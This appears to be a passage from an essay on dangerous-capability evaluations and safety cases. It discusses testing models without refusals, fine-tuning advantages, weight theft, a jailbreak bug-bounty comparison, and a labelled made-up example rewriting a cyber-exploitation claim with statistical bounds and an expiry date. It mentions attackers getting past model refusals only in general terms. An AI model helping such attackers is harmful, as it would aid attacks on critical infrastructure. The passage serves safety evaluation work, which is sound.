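Evaluators can also have access that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the ability to fine-tune it. If evaluators can do everything an attacker can, and they search at least as well, their best result should be at least as good as the attacker's.

Testing a version of the model without refusals helps in almost every case, because an attacker who gets past a model's refusals usually gets, at best, the help the model would have given without them. The advantage can be large, as GPT-5.6 Sol's Cybench scores showed before and after OpenAI verified the researchers' account.

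Fine-tuning gives evaluators an advantage only while attackers cannot fine-tune the model themselves. For a closed model with no fine-tuning service, a developer could train the model on worked solutions and show that it still fails. Attackers who can only send prompts would then have to find a wording or scaffold that helps more than that training did. They might find one, so the developer still needs to search for good prompts and scaffolds.

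Barnett and Thiergart stress that the advantage disappears if someone steals the weights, and they cite expert opinion that determined governments could already have stolen the weights of leading models in 2024. A safety case that depends on the advantage therefore also needs evidence that the weights are secure. For an open-weight model, the evaluators start with no advantage in access, although they may still have more skill, money or data than most attackers.

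A popular model has far more users than any evaluation team has members, and they have years to experiment, but this wider access does not guarantee a better search. Anthropic tested a similar comparison, though for safeguards rather than abilities. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report them. In October, Anthropic announced that it had met the goal, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September.

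Anthropic judged the result itself, and a system that is good at finding jailbreaks may be poor at raising a model's performance on a hard task. But developers could run the same comparison for elicitation by giving outsiders a model and a set of tasks, paying for the best results, and checking whether their own team matched them. A team that repeatedly beat the outsiders would have evidence for the assumption that Barnett and Thiergart consider hard to meet.

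A developer with a closed model can combine these approaches. The developer has less need to guess how large the margin should be when the evaluators have better access than attackers do. If the evaluators have no such advantage, as with an open-weight model or an attacker with private data, the safety case depends almost entirely on the margin.

### Rewriting an overbroad claim

Consider a made-up example. A developer writes: "Model X cannot exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. It failed our test in all 30 attempts." With more work, the developer could replace this with a claim that the evidence supports:

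> Model X does not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice on our 20 exploitation tasks, each of which apprentices solve at least half the time. We tried 40 ways of prompting the model and six scaffolds on separate development tasks, alone and in combination, until three further rounds of changes added less than one percentage point to the success rate. We then tested two versions of the model, neither of which refuses. We fine-tuned one of them on 500 worked solutions, which our customers cannot do. For each task and version, we ran 300 different prompts once each, and each run could use 50 million tokens, a web browser and standard security software. All 12,000 runs failed. With 95% confidence, our method succeeds less than 2.2% of the time on every task with either version, so ten independent attempts at one task would succeed at least once less than 20%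 of the time. To reach 50% in ten attempts, an attacker's method would have to succeed about three times as often as our upper bound. This claim does not cover attackers with stolen weights or private data on vulnerabilities. It expires on May 31, 2027, or earlier if we offer fine-tuning, if someone steals the weights, or if a public scaffold beats ours on the development tasks.

The bound allows for the number of comparisons, since twenty tasks and two versions give 40 separate bounds. To be 95% confident that all of them hold, the developer allows each one a 0.05/40, or 0.125%, chance of error. The upper limit on the success rate per attempt is then 1 − 0.00125^(1/300), or 2.2%. At AISI's average of about $10 for a run with this token limit, the 12,000 runs would cost about $120,000, which is much more than the cost of 30 runs but small compared with the budget for developing a leading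 model.

Each run uses a different prompt, so the bound covers the developer's method of writing prompts, not just one wording. It doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each failure. To include that attacker, the developer could run 300 chains of up to ten attempts for each task and version. If every chain failed, the chance of success within ten attempts would be below 2.2%, but the runs would cost about $1.2 million.

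The new claim gives details that the original lacked, and a critic could dispute several of them. The 20 tasks may be harder than the easiest real target. The margin protects against a method up to three times as successful as the bound, but an entirely new method might do much better. Even a 20% chance of a successful attack on a power station may be unacceptable, in which case the developer should set a lower threshold than the apprentices' 50%.

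The six-month limit has a precedent in Anthropic's 2024 policy, under which the company would repeat its full assessment of a model after six months of accumulated improvements, or sooner if effective compute had grown fourfold. OpenAI also says in its governance framework that it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release "may no longer hold".

An expiry date is useful only if the developer acts on it. Goemans and colleagues ask for a written procedure for revising the safety case when circumstances change, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. They also warn that developers have strong incentives to keep a model on the market. A developer could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance who will repeat the tests and which results would lead to new restrictions.

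For an open-weight model, an expiry date would tell readers when to stop relying on the claim, but it would not make anyone safer, because the developer cannot withdraw the model. Excluding stolen weights would also be pointless, since anyone can download them. The developer would have to fine-tune the model as well as a capable attacker could, and leave a margin for several years of improvement in tools and data.
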